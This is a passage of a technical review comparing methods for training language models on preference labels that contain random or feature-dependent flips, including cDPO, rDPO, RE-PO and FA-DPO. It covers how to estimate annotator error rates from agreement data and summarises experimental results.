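| −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.07 |

Only the mixture limits the influence of a label that strongly contradicts the model. Under the mixture, the label's pull is the plain pull multiplied by the probability, from Bayes' rule, that the answer was not random. At Δ = −4, this probability is 0.9 × 0.018 / 0.066, or 24%. The pull peaks at 0.63 when Δ is about −1.5 and falls towards zero as Δ decreases further, because a random answer becomes the more likely explanation.

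Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO subtracts ε from the gradient weight plain DPO gives each label, while rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). Neither amount depends on Δ, so neither method can adjust contradictory labels differently from the rest, and both work through their effect on the correct labels.

Suppose that everyone prefers one response to another, but one of the 20 people who label the pair gives the wrong label. The model already scores the better response 4 points higher. In the next table, a positive number means a push further towards the better response.

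| Loss | 19 correct labels | One wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.34 | −0.98 | −0.64 |
| Mixture | 0.32 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| cDPO | −0.61 | −0.93 | −1.54 |
| rDPO | 1.40 | −1.04 | 0.36 |

Under the plain loss, the wrong label outweighs the 19 correct ones, and training narrows the score difference to about 2.9, where the model predicts 95% agreement. Under rDPO, the wrong label pulls slightly harder than under the plain loss, but the correct labels pull four times as hard, so the total pull equals that of 20 correct labels under the plain loss. cDPO pulls the model back even when a label is correct, once the model's confidence in it exceeds 95%. This prevents overconfidence but does not undo the flipped label's effect.

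Each approach has a drawback. The mixture relies on the model's scores being a good guide to which labels are random. If the model is confidently wrong, the mixture ignores the correct labels that would fix it, much as RIME's filter can in robot training. rDPO's pull never falls below 0.056 at this flip rate, however well the model agrees with a label. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so a flexible enough model could keep reducing the rDPO loss forever by widening every score difference, including those on flipped pairs.

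### Random flips weaken preferences without reversing them

As long as ε is below one half, symmetric flips don't change which response most labels favour on average, but they bring the shares closer to 50:50. Suppose 80% of attentive people prefer A to B. With enough data, each loss leads the model to predict the following share for A.

| Flip rate | Share in the labels | Plain loss | Mixture | cDPO | rDPO |
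|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 77% | 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 30% | 62% | 62% | 80% | 55% | 80% |

cDPO moves the prediction in the wrong direction because it smooths labels that the flips have already smoothed. The mixture and rDPO both recover the true share. Chowdhury and colleagues list bias as a drawback of the mixture as well as of cDPO, since in both cases the average loss over flipped labels differs from the loss on clean ones. For the mixture this is a weak objection. Its loss has a different value, but it is still smallest at the right answer.

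*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared the four losses in a simulation with known true preferences. The simulated person had 10 or 50 weights and answered 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons by the logit formula. The researchers then flipped some answers at random. The table gives the distance between the estimated and true weights as a fraction of the size of the true weights. RW-DPO is the researchers' own method.

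| Flip rate | Plain loss | cDPO | rDPO | Mixture | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.445 | 0.311 | 0.178 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.212 | 0.227 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.612 | 0.303 | 0.289 | 0.285 |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.404 | 0.398 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.667 | 0.634 | 0.612 |

cDPO did worse than the plain loss at every flip rate, as the calculation above would predict. The mixture did slightly better than rDPO throughout. Almost all of the improvement was in the size of the weights. The angle between the estimated and true weights, which determines how the model ranks options, averaged 21 to 22 degrees for every method, including the plain loss. A developer who only needs to know which of two options people prefer would gain very little from any of these corrections.

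These results depend on access to correct labels. Luo and colleagues chose each method's settings, including ε, using a fifth of the comparisons whose labels they had left correct. Someone with real data has no such set unless they pay for more careful annotation.

### Language models trained on flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on a simple task, writing positive film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small and now very old language model, completed the openings of IMDb reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored the results between 0 and 1. The researchers removed near-ties by keeping only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 training steps, the average scores were 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. Plain DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99.

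They repeated the test with a separate reward model. Training on its scores gave 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. Smoothing helped here, although it had hurt in DPO.

The small differences in this experiment may not mean much. Plain DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, and these changes were larger than the final gap between it and cDPO. rDPO, however, stayed at 0.99 throughout.

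The theory by Chowdhury and colleagues implies that this test was easy. They prove, for a simplified type of model, that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%. The capacity formula gives 1.9, 8 and 34 times as many. If rDPO could match clean training with the same 10,000 pairs and 40% flips, a few hundred clean pairs would probably have been enough.

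In a harder and more recent set-up, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers, for two passes through the data. Each trained model then answered 2,000 prompts, and they used a separate reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good. Each figure is an average over three runs.

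| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Luo and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the exact share of labels they had flipped. Even so, cDPO did worse than plain DPO, and with 30% of labels flipped, rDPO recovered only about a third of the performance lost to the flips.

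Flips affected the models' answers much more than their ability to rank answers. With plain DPO, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the share of held-out comparisons that the model ranked correctly from 66.7% to 65.3%, but cut its win rate by more than 15 points. On flipped data, cDPO had the best ranking accuracy of all the methods and the worst win rate. This fits the simulation, where random flips shrank preferences without changing their direction. A model that learns weaker preferences may still rank answers correctly but change its own writing less.

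If so, some of the damage comes from training the model too gently, and more training should offset it. Plain DPO scored 37.8% after one pass through clean labels but 41.7% after two passes through labels with 20% flipped. After one pass, plain DPO and the two corrected versions, cDPO and rDPO, were within about one point of each other on average, and they separated only in the second pass. We would expect this from the formulas, because the model is identical to the reference model before training, so Δ is zero for every pair and each loss weights every label equally.

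In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose labels mark which of two responses is safer. They trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 of its comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the trained model's answer was safer than the dataset's preferred one, and a separate classifier counted unsafe answers. Before any training, the model won 40.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's comparisons, and 73% of its answers were classified as unsafe.

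| Method | Wins, no flips | Wins, 30% flipped | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57% | 69% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60% | 71% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 58% | 66% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17% | 32% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13% | 22% |

Dr. DPO uses a more conservative objective that makes training less sensitive to labels with a high loss. Liu and colleagues propose CompassDPO and conclude that it holds up better than the other methods as more labels are flipped. The table only partly supports this. With 30% of labels flipped, CompassDPO lost 4.8 points of its win rate, twice as many as plain DPO, and it already had most of its lead without any flips. But training without flips had raised plain DPO's win rate by only 4 points, so the flips removed about 60% of its improvement, compared with about 25% of CompassDPO's.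 The safety scores may also be too high for any method that makes a model refuse more often. In tests on another model, training with CompassDPO led to more refusals of harmless requests than plain DPO did, but fewer than Dr. DPO.

On two larger models without added flips, rDPO again beat plain DPO, and plain DPO beat cDPO. On Llama-3-8B, for example, 7% of answers were unsafe with rDPO, 27% with plain DPO and 38% with cDPO. rDPO may have corrected mistakes that were already in the dataset. Or its extra pull on every label may simply have trained the model harder, since the order of the results matches the order of the pulls. An experiment that tuned the training time and β separately for each method could distinguish between these explanations.

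None of these three teams tried the mixture likelihood on a language model, although it was the original correction and did well in the simulation by Luo and colleagues. Its advantage may be smaller on language models. With β = 0.01, as in their language-model runs, the bracket in the formula for Δ has to reach −400 before Δ reaches −4, and when Δ is near zero the mixture and cDPO have almost the same gradient.

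### Assuming the wrong flip rate

The mixture, cDPO and rDPO all need a value for ε, which a developer with real data doesn't know. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. They did something similar with an Anthropic dataset of human comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, where they added no flips and tried rDPO with ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

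An ε of 0.1 worked best. Llama-2-7B's win rate improved by 51% with rDPO, 46% with plain DPO and 39% with cDPO, compared with its win rate before preference training. The comparison gave rDPO an advantage, because the researchers tuned ε for rDPO and used the same value for cDPO. Their results also don't show that 10% of the labels were wrong, because 0.1 was the lowest value they tried and ε can improve training for reasons unrelated to the number of wrong labels.

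In the simulation by Luo and colleagues, methods that assume label errors did worse than the plain loss when there were none. With no labels flipped, the plain loss had an error of 0.162. The mixture had 0.311 and rDPO 0.445, because their settings always assumed some noise. With only 10% of labels flipped, both did better than the plain loss.

Assuming too much noise exaggerates people's preferences. If 80% of attentive people prefer A and the true flip rate is 5%, 77% of the labels favour A. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 15% will calculate a true share of (0.77 − 0.15)/0.7, or 89%. One who assumes 25% will get 104%, which is impossible, and training will push the score difference up without limit. Nowak's advice to err on the high side does not apply here, because the aim is to estimate how strong the preferences are. It applies to a search for the right hypothesis, where assuming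 too high an error rate only slows learning.

Experiments with added flips can also understate the true error rate, because the original labels contain mistakes too. If 10% of labels are wrong at the start and a researcher flips 10% of all labels at random, 18% are wrong afterwards (a few flips correct existing mistakes). With its error rate set to 10%, rDPO then corrects for little more than half of the errors. This could help explain why rDPO fell short in the UltraFeedback experiment even though Luo and colleagues set it to the rate they had added.

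### Methods that do not need a flip rate

RW-DPO gives every comparison its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and replaces the label's probability with

P(label) = wσ(Δ) + (1 − w)σ(−Δ)

With w = 1, the formula is plain DPO. With w = 1/2, the label has no effect, and with w = 0 it counts as the opposite label. If every comparison had the same weight, 1 − ε, the formula would be the mixture likelihood. RW-DPO estimates the weights during training and penalises any weight below 1, so a label keeps its full weight unless it contradicts the model strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

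CompassDPO blends in the reversed loss for the few pairs in each batch that contradict the model most, and it partly caps the highest losses. When Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately, the cap improved results more. This is some evidence that limiting the influence of contradictory labels, as the mixture does, matters more than reversing them.

Developers must still choose settings for both methods. RW-DPO needs a cut-off for how strongly a label may contradict the model before the label loses weight, and CompassDPO needs a limit on how much loss it may reverse. Liu and colleagues found similar results for limits between 5% and 40%, which is reassuring because developers wouldn't know the right value in advance.

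Like RIME, RW-DPO and CompassDPO need a roughly accurate model before they overrule labels. RW-DPO uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training, and CompassDPO reverses nothing for the first 30%. When Liu and colleagues removed this delay, the method could do worse than plain DPO.

No method can detect flips perfectly, because a flipped label on a close pair looks just like an honest minority opinion. Luo and colleagues consider an ideal observer who knows the true preferences and has to decide from a single label whether someone flipped it. If the label is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or not, the observer is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|Δ|)), where Δ is now the true score difference. That is 27% at a difference of 1 and 2% at a difference of 4.

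In the UltraFeedback experiment, RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the others. When 10% of labels were flipped, only a quarter of the labels it down-weighted were flips. Its settings did not allow it to fully reverse a label, and the lowest weight it could assign was 0.54, which is close to ignoring the label.

PLC-DPO, an earlier method by Cho and colleagues, estimates how likely each label is to be correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. Luo and colleagues calculated that the share of its corrections that fell on flipped pairs equalled the flip rate, so it was no better than chance at finding them. They present this as a point in favour of RW-DPO, whose corrections are better targeted. But PLC-DPO won just as often as RW-DPO, which suggests that the high win rates did not come from finding the flips. Both methods beat plain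 DPO even when nobody had flipped any labels, so they may mainly be better ways of training on UltraFeedback.

### What random flips leave out

In the language-model experiments, the researchers flipped every label with the same probability, independently of the pair and of the other flips, so the errors were symmetric by design. As with simulated respondents, a method's success in handling these errors doesn't show that people make such errors.

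Which methods work depends on which comparisons have flipped labels. In one version of their simulation, Luo and colleagues flipped labels only on easy comparisons, as when a person clicks the wrong button. The learned weights were 8.6 degrees from the true direction with the plain loss, 8.4 with rDPO, and 5.3 with both the mixture and RW-DPO, compared with 4.5 with perfect labels. Limiting the influence of labels that contradict the model helps most here, because a wrong label on an easy pair contradicts it strongly.

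In another version, labels were flipped more often when a feature that didn't affect the person's preferences had a high value. When this feature had a skewed distribution, the plain loss and rDPO both missed the true direction by an average of 34 degrees. RW-DPO did best, with an average error of 32 degrees. At a flip rate of 40%, every method was off by about 58 degrees or more. The model learns a false preference from such errors, and assuming a single flip rate does not remove it.

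Like the two-option perception experiments, these tests can't show whether errors spread evenly over several wrong answers. Chowdhury and colleagues extend rDPO to rankings of several responses by assuming that every wrong ranking is equally likely, but their experiments do not test this assumption. Four responses have 23 wrong rankings, and the assumption implies that a person is as likely to reverse the entire list as to swap the two middle responses. This seems much less plausible than a constant flip rate for pairs, since people presumably confuse similar responses more often than they put the worst one first.

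## Records of human annotation

In the training experiments, researchers knew how many labels they had flipped. A developer with real comparisons has no error-free labels to check them against and often knows only how frequently raters agree. The agreement rate is evidence about the error rate, but it is easy to convert one into the other incorrectly.

### From agreement to reliability

Suppose two raters with the same preferences answer the same question independently. With probability α² both answer deliberately, and they agree. Otherwise at least one of them picks at random, and a uniformly random pick matches the other answer with probability 1/m. Therefore

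P(two raters agree) = α² + (1 − α²)/m

With two options, the agreement rate A equals (1 + α²)/2, so α = √(2A − 1). If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, α is √0.46, or 0.68, and the flip rate is 16%. The flip rate is lower than the 27% disagreement rate because a disagreement can come from either rater's mistake, which makes disagreements nearly twice as common as one rater's mistakes. Subtracting the agreement rate from 100% gives the flip rate only if one side of the comparison is always correct, as when a rater's answers are checked against known answers.

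A developer who confuses the two will overcorrect. If everyone prefers one response and the true flip rate is 16%, correcting for 27% gives that response an impossible share of 124%.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduce a training method called ROPO in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*. They report that human annotators, the dataset's own labels and two language models agreed with one another on 57% to 76% of comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They infer that roughly 25% to 45% of labels are noisy, which is about one minus the agreement. But none of these sources is known to be correct. If any two sources being compared are equally reliable, the flip rate is between 14% and 31%. The human annotators judged only 200 pairs of summaries, and 57% agreement on that many pairs is compatible with flip rates from about 24% to 50%.

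In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. They agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Wu contrasts this with the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators that the dataset's creators had reported. The existing labels are earlier annotators' choices, not a error-free reference, so the formula for two fallible raters applies to both figures.

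| Comparison | Agreement | One minus agreement | Flip rate if both raters are equally reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, lowest figure | 57% | 43% | 31% |
| Liang and colleagues, highest figure | 76% | 24% | 14% |
| HH-RLHF researchers and annotators | 63% | 37% | 25% |
| Wu's participants and HH-RLHF labels | 56% | 44% | 33% |

If two raters are not equally reliable, their agreement rate on two options is (1 + α₁α₂)/2, which is not enough to determine both α₁ and α₂. With three raters, the pairwise agreement rates are enough to determine all three values. If A and B agree on 76% of pairs, A and C on 70%, and B and C on 65%, the products of their α values are 0.52, 0.40 and 0.30. Solving for each rater gives flip rates of 8%, 19% and 26% for A, B and C.

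The formula can also be used to check claims about noise. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. If 40% were a flip rate, two raters would agree only 52% of the time, less than any figure in the table.

### Errors and differences of opinion

The formula assumes that the raters want the same thing. If nobody made mistakes but 16% of people sincerely preferred the less popular response in every pair, two raters would still agree 73% of the time. When a share s of people hold the majority view, agreement is (1 + α²(2s − 1)²)/2, so many combinations of error and sincere disagreement produce the same agreement rate. Liang and colleagues attribute noisy labels to "inherent differences in annotators' preferences", which are not errors.

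Asking the same person twice helps separate noise from sincere disagreement, because a sincere minority view is the same both times. For example, if people repeat their own answers 85% of the time, α is 0.84 and the flip rate is 8%. If they agree with other people only 73% of the time, the disagreement that flips don't explain implies that about 10% sincerely hold the minority view on a typical pair. But repetition can make raters look too reliable, because they may remember their first answer, misread the text in the same way twice or favour the same side of the screen.

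Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, estimate that repeating 5% of the questions would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. For 10,000 labels, that means 500 repeats, which together would measure self-agreement with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats to assess one annotator, but even 20 would leave a standard error of eight points.

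Few public datasets include cases where the same person rated the same item more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found some in PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, and looked for similar questions in PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is. Both use scales of about 100 points. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical PRISM items scored by the same person, 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

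The paper also gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs. That count may include different responses to the same prompt, which a consistent person could well score differently. Neither figure converts directly into α, because a 15-point change reverses a choice between two responses only if their scores were close.

Questions with obvious answers, similar to catch trials, avoid the problem of memory. Ghafouri and colleagues picked four pairs of PluriHarms prompts in which one prompt seemed clearly more harmful. In 7.9% of 392 comparisons, the rater scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. If these were random answers to a two-option question, the random-answer rate would be about 16%, because half of random answers are correct by chance.

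This estimate is rough because it leaves out smaller reversals and a single researcher decided which prompt was worse. In one pair, both prompts ask which household objects people use to injure themselves, but one adds that the writer wants to avoid the risks. A rater who thought the addition sounded like an excuse would count as making an error.

Several labels for each item can show how noise is distributed across items as well as how much there is. The table compares two populations in which two raters agree 73% of the time. In the first, every pair has a flip rate of 16%. In the second, everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and answers at random on the rest.

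| Split among five raters | Same flip rate on every pair | Clear pairs and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 42% | 49% |
| 4 to 1 | 40% | 17% |
| 3 to 2 | 18% | 34% |

A constant error rate produces many lone dissenters, while errors concentrated on close pairs produce many near-even splits. A developer with five labels per pair could use this difference to test the symmetric model. Near-even splits could also come from sincere disagreement, so the test is more informative when combined with repeats. Wu cites a study in which annotators' preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples, mostly for systematic reasons rather than random noise.

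### Predicting which labels are wrong

The method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, called FA-DPO, gives each comparison its own flip rate:

ε = σ(ω₀ + ω·h)

Here h is a list of features, and the weights ω determine how much each raises or lowers the flip rate. The features are the averages and differences of the two responses' lengths, language-model probabilities and implied rewards. The training loss is the mixture likelihood with this ε in place of a constant.

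The method has to estimate the flip rates and people's preferences from the same labels. It first trains the flip model, using what the language model has already learned, then alternates between updating the two models. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, this warm-up raised the language model's win rate from 53% to 83%.

The paper proves that training recovers the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the flip rates converge to the right values if the preferences are accurate. In practice, neither is known in advance. If 62% of labels on a type of comparison favour one response, the true share could be 80% with a flip rate of 30%, or 62% with no flips. The features can separate these cases only if they affect errors and preferences differently. Length may not do so, since people may sincerely care how long an answer is.

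To test the method, the researchers calculated a flip probability for each pair from the features and flipped every pair with a probability above 0.8. They adjusted the calculation to get the total number of flips they wanted. They gave FA-DPO only the length features. The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test comparisons that the model ranked correctly, and the win rate compares its answers with those it gave before preference training.

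| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 20% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68% | 59% | 52% | 67% | 56% | 64% |
| cDPO | 67% | 59% | 54% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| rDPO | 70% | 62% | 48% | 66% | 55% | 58% |
| ROPO | 71% | 59% | 54% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| FA-DPO | 73% | 70% | 71% | 67% | 67% | 70% |

When Luo and colleagues flipped 30% of labels at random, plain DPO lost less than two points of ranking accuracy. Here it lost 13 points at the same flip rate, although the models and test sets differ. As in Luo and colleagues' simulation, the model seems to have learned a false rule from flips that follow a feature.

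This simulation is good evidence that feature-dependent errors can do serious harm, but weak evidence about how people err. The simulated annotator gets every flagged pair wrong, so its errors are much easier to predict than a tired person's. Without added flips, FA-DPO improved accuracy by five points over plain DPO but did not improve the win rate. The accuracy gain is also weak evidence about human mistakes, because AI systems produced UltraFeedback's labels.

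### Estimating reliability during training

Cao and colleagues' method, RE-PO, estimates the reliability of each annotator instead of using features of the text. It builds on a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Let η be the probability that an annotator's label is correct and p the probability that the language model gives to that label. The probability that this particular label is correct is then

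w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

For an annotator with η = 0.9, a label the model considers 80% likely gets a weight w of 0.97, and one it considers 2% likely gets 0.16. The method trains the model on the recorded label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w, then moves η towards the annotator's average w and repeats.

Cao and colleagues prove that η, their estimate of an annotator's reliability, converges to the true value if the language model already predicts preferences perfectly. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable. In a test with one or two simulated annotators, the estimates closely followed the true reliability, but they had added the noise at random and used another AI system's labels as the truth.

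The main RE-PO experiments assume a single annotator, because the datasets don't record who or what produced each label. With DPO, RE-PO then follows the same gradient as the mixture likelihood with one flip rate for all pairs, and the only addition is that it estimates this rate during training. These experiments therefore test the symmetric model on language models, using the version that did well in Luo and colleagues' simulation.

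Cao and colleagues tried RE-PO with four training losses. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, standard | With smoothing | With RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | With smoothing | With RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
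| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight cases and beat label smoothing in six. rDPO scored 28.1 on Mistral and 37.3 on Llama, below plain DPO on both. RE-PO's largest gain, seven points for DPO on Mistral, depended on starting η at 0.9. Starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave gains of only two to three points.

RE-PO also did better than plain DPO on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 identified people labelled comparisons. Length-adjusted win rates rose from 28.8 to 31.8 on Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 on Llama. The method treated most of these people as reliable and largely discounted the labels of a smaller group. Because the comparison is with plain DPO, the improvement could come from allowing for noise at all, and estimating a separate noise rate for each person may have added little.

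An annotator can also have a low η without being careless. If most annotators prefer detailed answers and one consistently prefers short ones, the method will learn the majority's preference and count the other person's labels as errors. Asking that person the same questions again would show that they are reliable.

### Answers without a settled preference

The methods described so far assume that each rater has an intended choice and sometimes fails to report it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many answers don't reflect a settled preference. They distinguish "non-attitudes", where the person has no view but has to answer, from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

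The symmetric channel can treat a non-attitude as a random pick, as long as such picks are equally common on every question. A constructed preference is harder to model this way. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a score of 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. If wording caused the difference, the rater might answer 100 every time the first question was repeated. A test based on exact repeats would then show no noise, even though the answer is weak evidence of what the rater thinks of such requests.

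Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given identical content very different scores, and judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences. They report that all the cases involving generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. But they had used the content to tell the two categories apart, so this result follows partly from their definition.

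Wu's study tests whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. Each participant compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained ten of their choices on a separate page. For four of those ten, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants explicitly objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and many gave reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected.

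The swap came after the choice, so the original click could have accurately recorded what the person preferred at the time, and the 91% is not an error rate for labels. Some participants had also noticed more than they said, since nine who never objected described the manipulation afterwards. Wu considers the difference between noticing and objecting unimportant for training because annotation platforms record only the click. But real platforms don't swap the answers, and whether people silently noticed is important evidence of whether they had a preference. The study shows more clearly that a plausible written explanation is poor evidence that a label is right.

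Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF with some labels reversed at random. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's ranking accuracy by less than a percentage point. The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers halved at a flip rate of 16% for that model and 33% for a larger one. Symmetric flips are expected to shrink this difference, though Wu presents the effect as a hidden failure because developers usually monitor accuracy. In theory, the difference halves at a flip rate of 25% for a nearly even preference and 15% for one that 95% of people share.

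Concentrated errors did more damage than random ones. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences changed 40% of the reward model's test predictions, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences changed 23% and random reversals changed 20%. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' suggestion that errors on similar items can be less harmful. But Wu reversed every close pair, whereas indecision would reverse only about half, so the experiment exaggerates the harm from indecision. It does not exaggerate the harm from a bias that consistently pushes close choices the wrong way.

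### Filtering inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme and within random sets of that person's scores. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting any score above 50 as harmful.

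Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the set had about 150 prompts, these changes together make up 18.6% of it, but removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11%. Drawing from a random half of the raters would also change some verdicts on prompts with average scores near 50.

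The more consistent half also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise, because it goes with more permissive judgements. Uniformly random scores would also pull a rater's average towards 50, but they can't easily explain such a large gap, because about two thirds of a person's scores would have to be random to lower an average of 70 by 13 points.

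A more serious problem is that the measure compares scores for different prompts. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt 100, whether it asks about methods or prevention, will look perfectly consistent, while one who distinguishes between them will look inconsistent and, on average, more permissive. Filtering could therefore remove some of the more discerning raters and leave the strictest. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering improves reward models.

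### The case for a crude rate

A constant error rate can still be a reasonable choice even if most of this evidence is right, because many datasets have one label per pair, no repeated questions and no record of who answered. Developers can't use such data to estimate how errors vary, but they still have to decide how far one contradictory label should move the model. A constant rate in the mixture likelihood is a safer default than the plain loss. RE-PO's results with a single assumed annotator support this argument, although the labels in those datasets were probably not all equally likely to be wrong.

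Sometimes the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate. ROPO's loss for a label is σ(−Δ), and the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to one. With a flip rate of ε, the average loss is therefore (1 − 2ε) times the loss on clean labels, plus ε, so the same model minimises both for any constant ε below one half. However, this loss recovers only the direction of a preference. If 80% of people prefer one response, the loss keeps falling as the model's predicted share rises towards 100%. Liang and colleagues recommend combining ROPO's loss with the ordinary DPO loss, but the combined loss is no longer guaranteed to have the same minimiser with and without noise.

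Assuming a constant error rate can help even when the real rate varies. *When Human Preferences Flip* repeated its test of feature-dependent flips on HH_Golden, a dataset with much clearer differences between responses. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO won 27% of comparisons. The two methods that assume a constant rate, cDPO and rDPO, won 49% and 54%, and FA-DPO won 79%. But on UltraFeedback with Llama-3.1-8B and the same share of flips, plain DPO, cDPO and rDPO all won 56%, while FA-DPO won 69%. Assuming a constant rate therefore does not always help. A developer who can repeat a few hundred questions can check whether the assumed rate is at least plausible.
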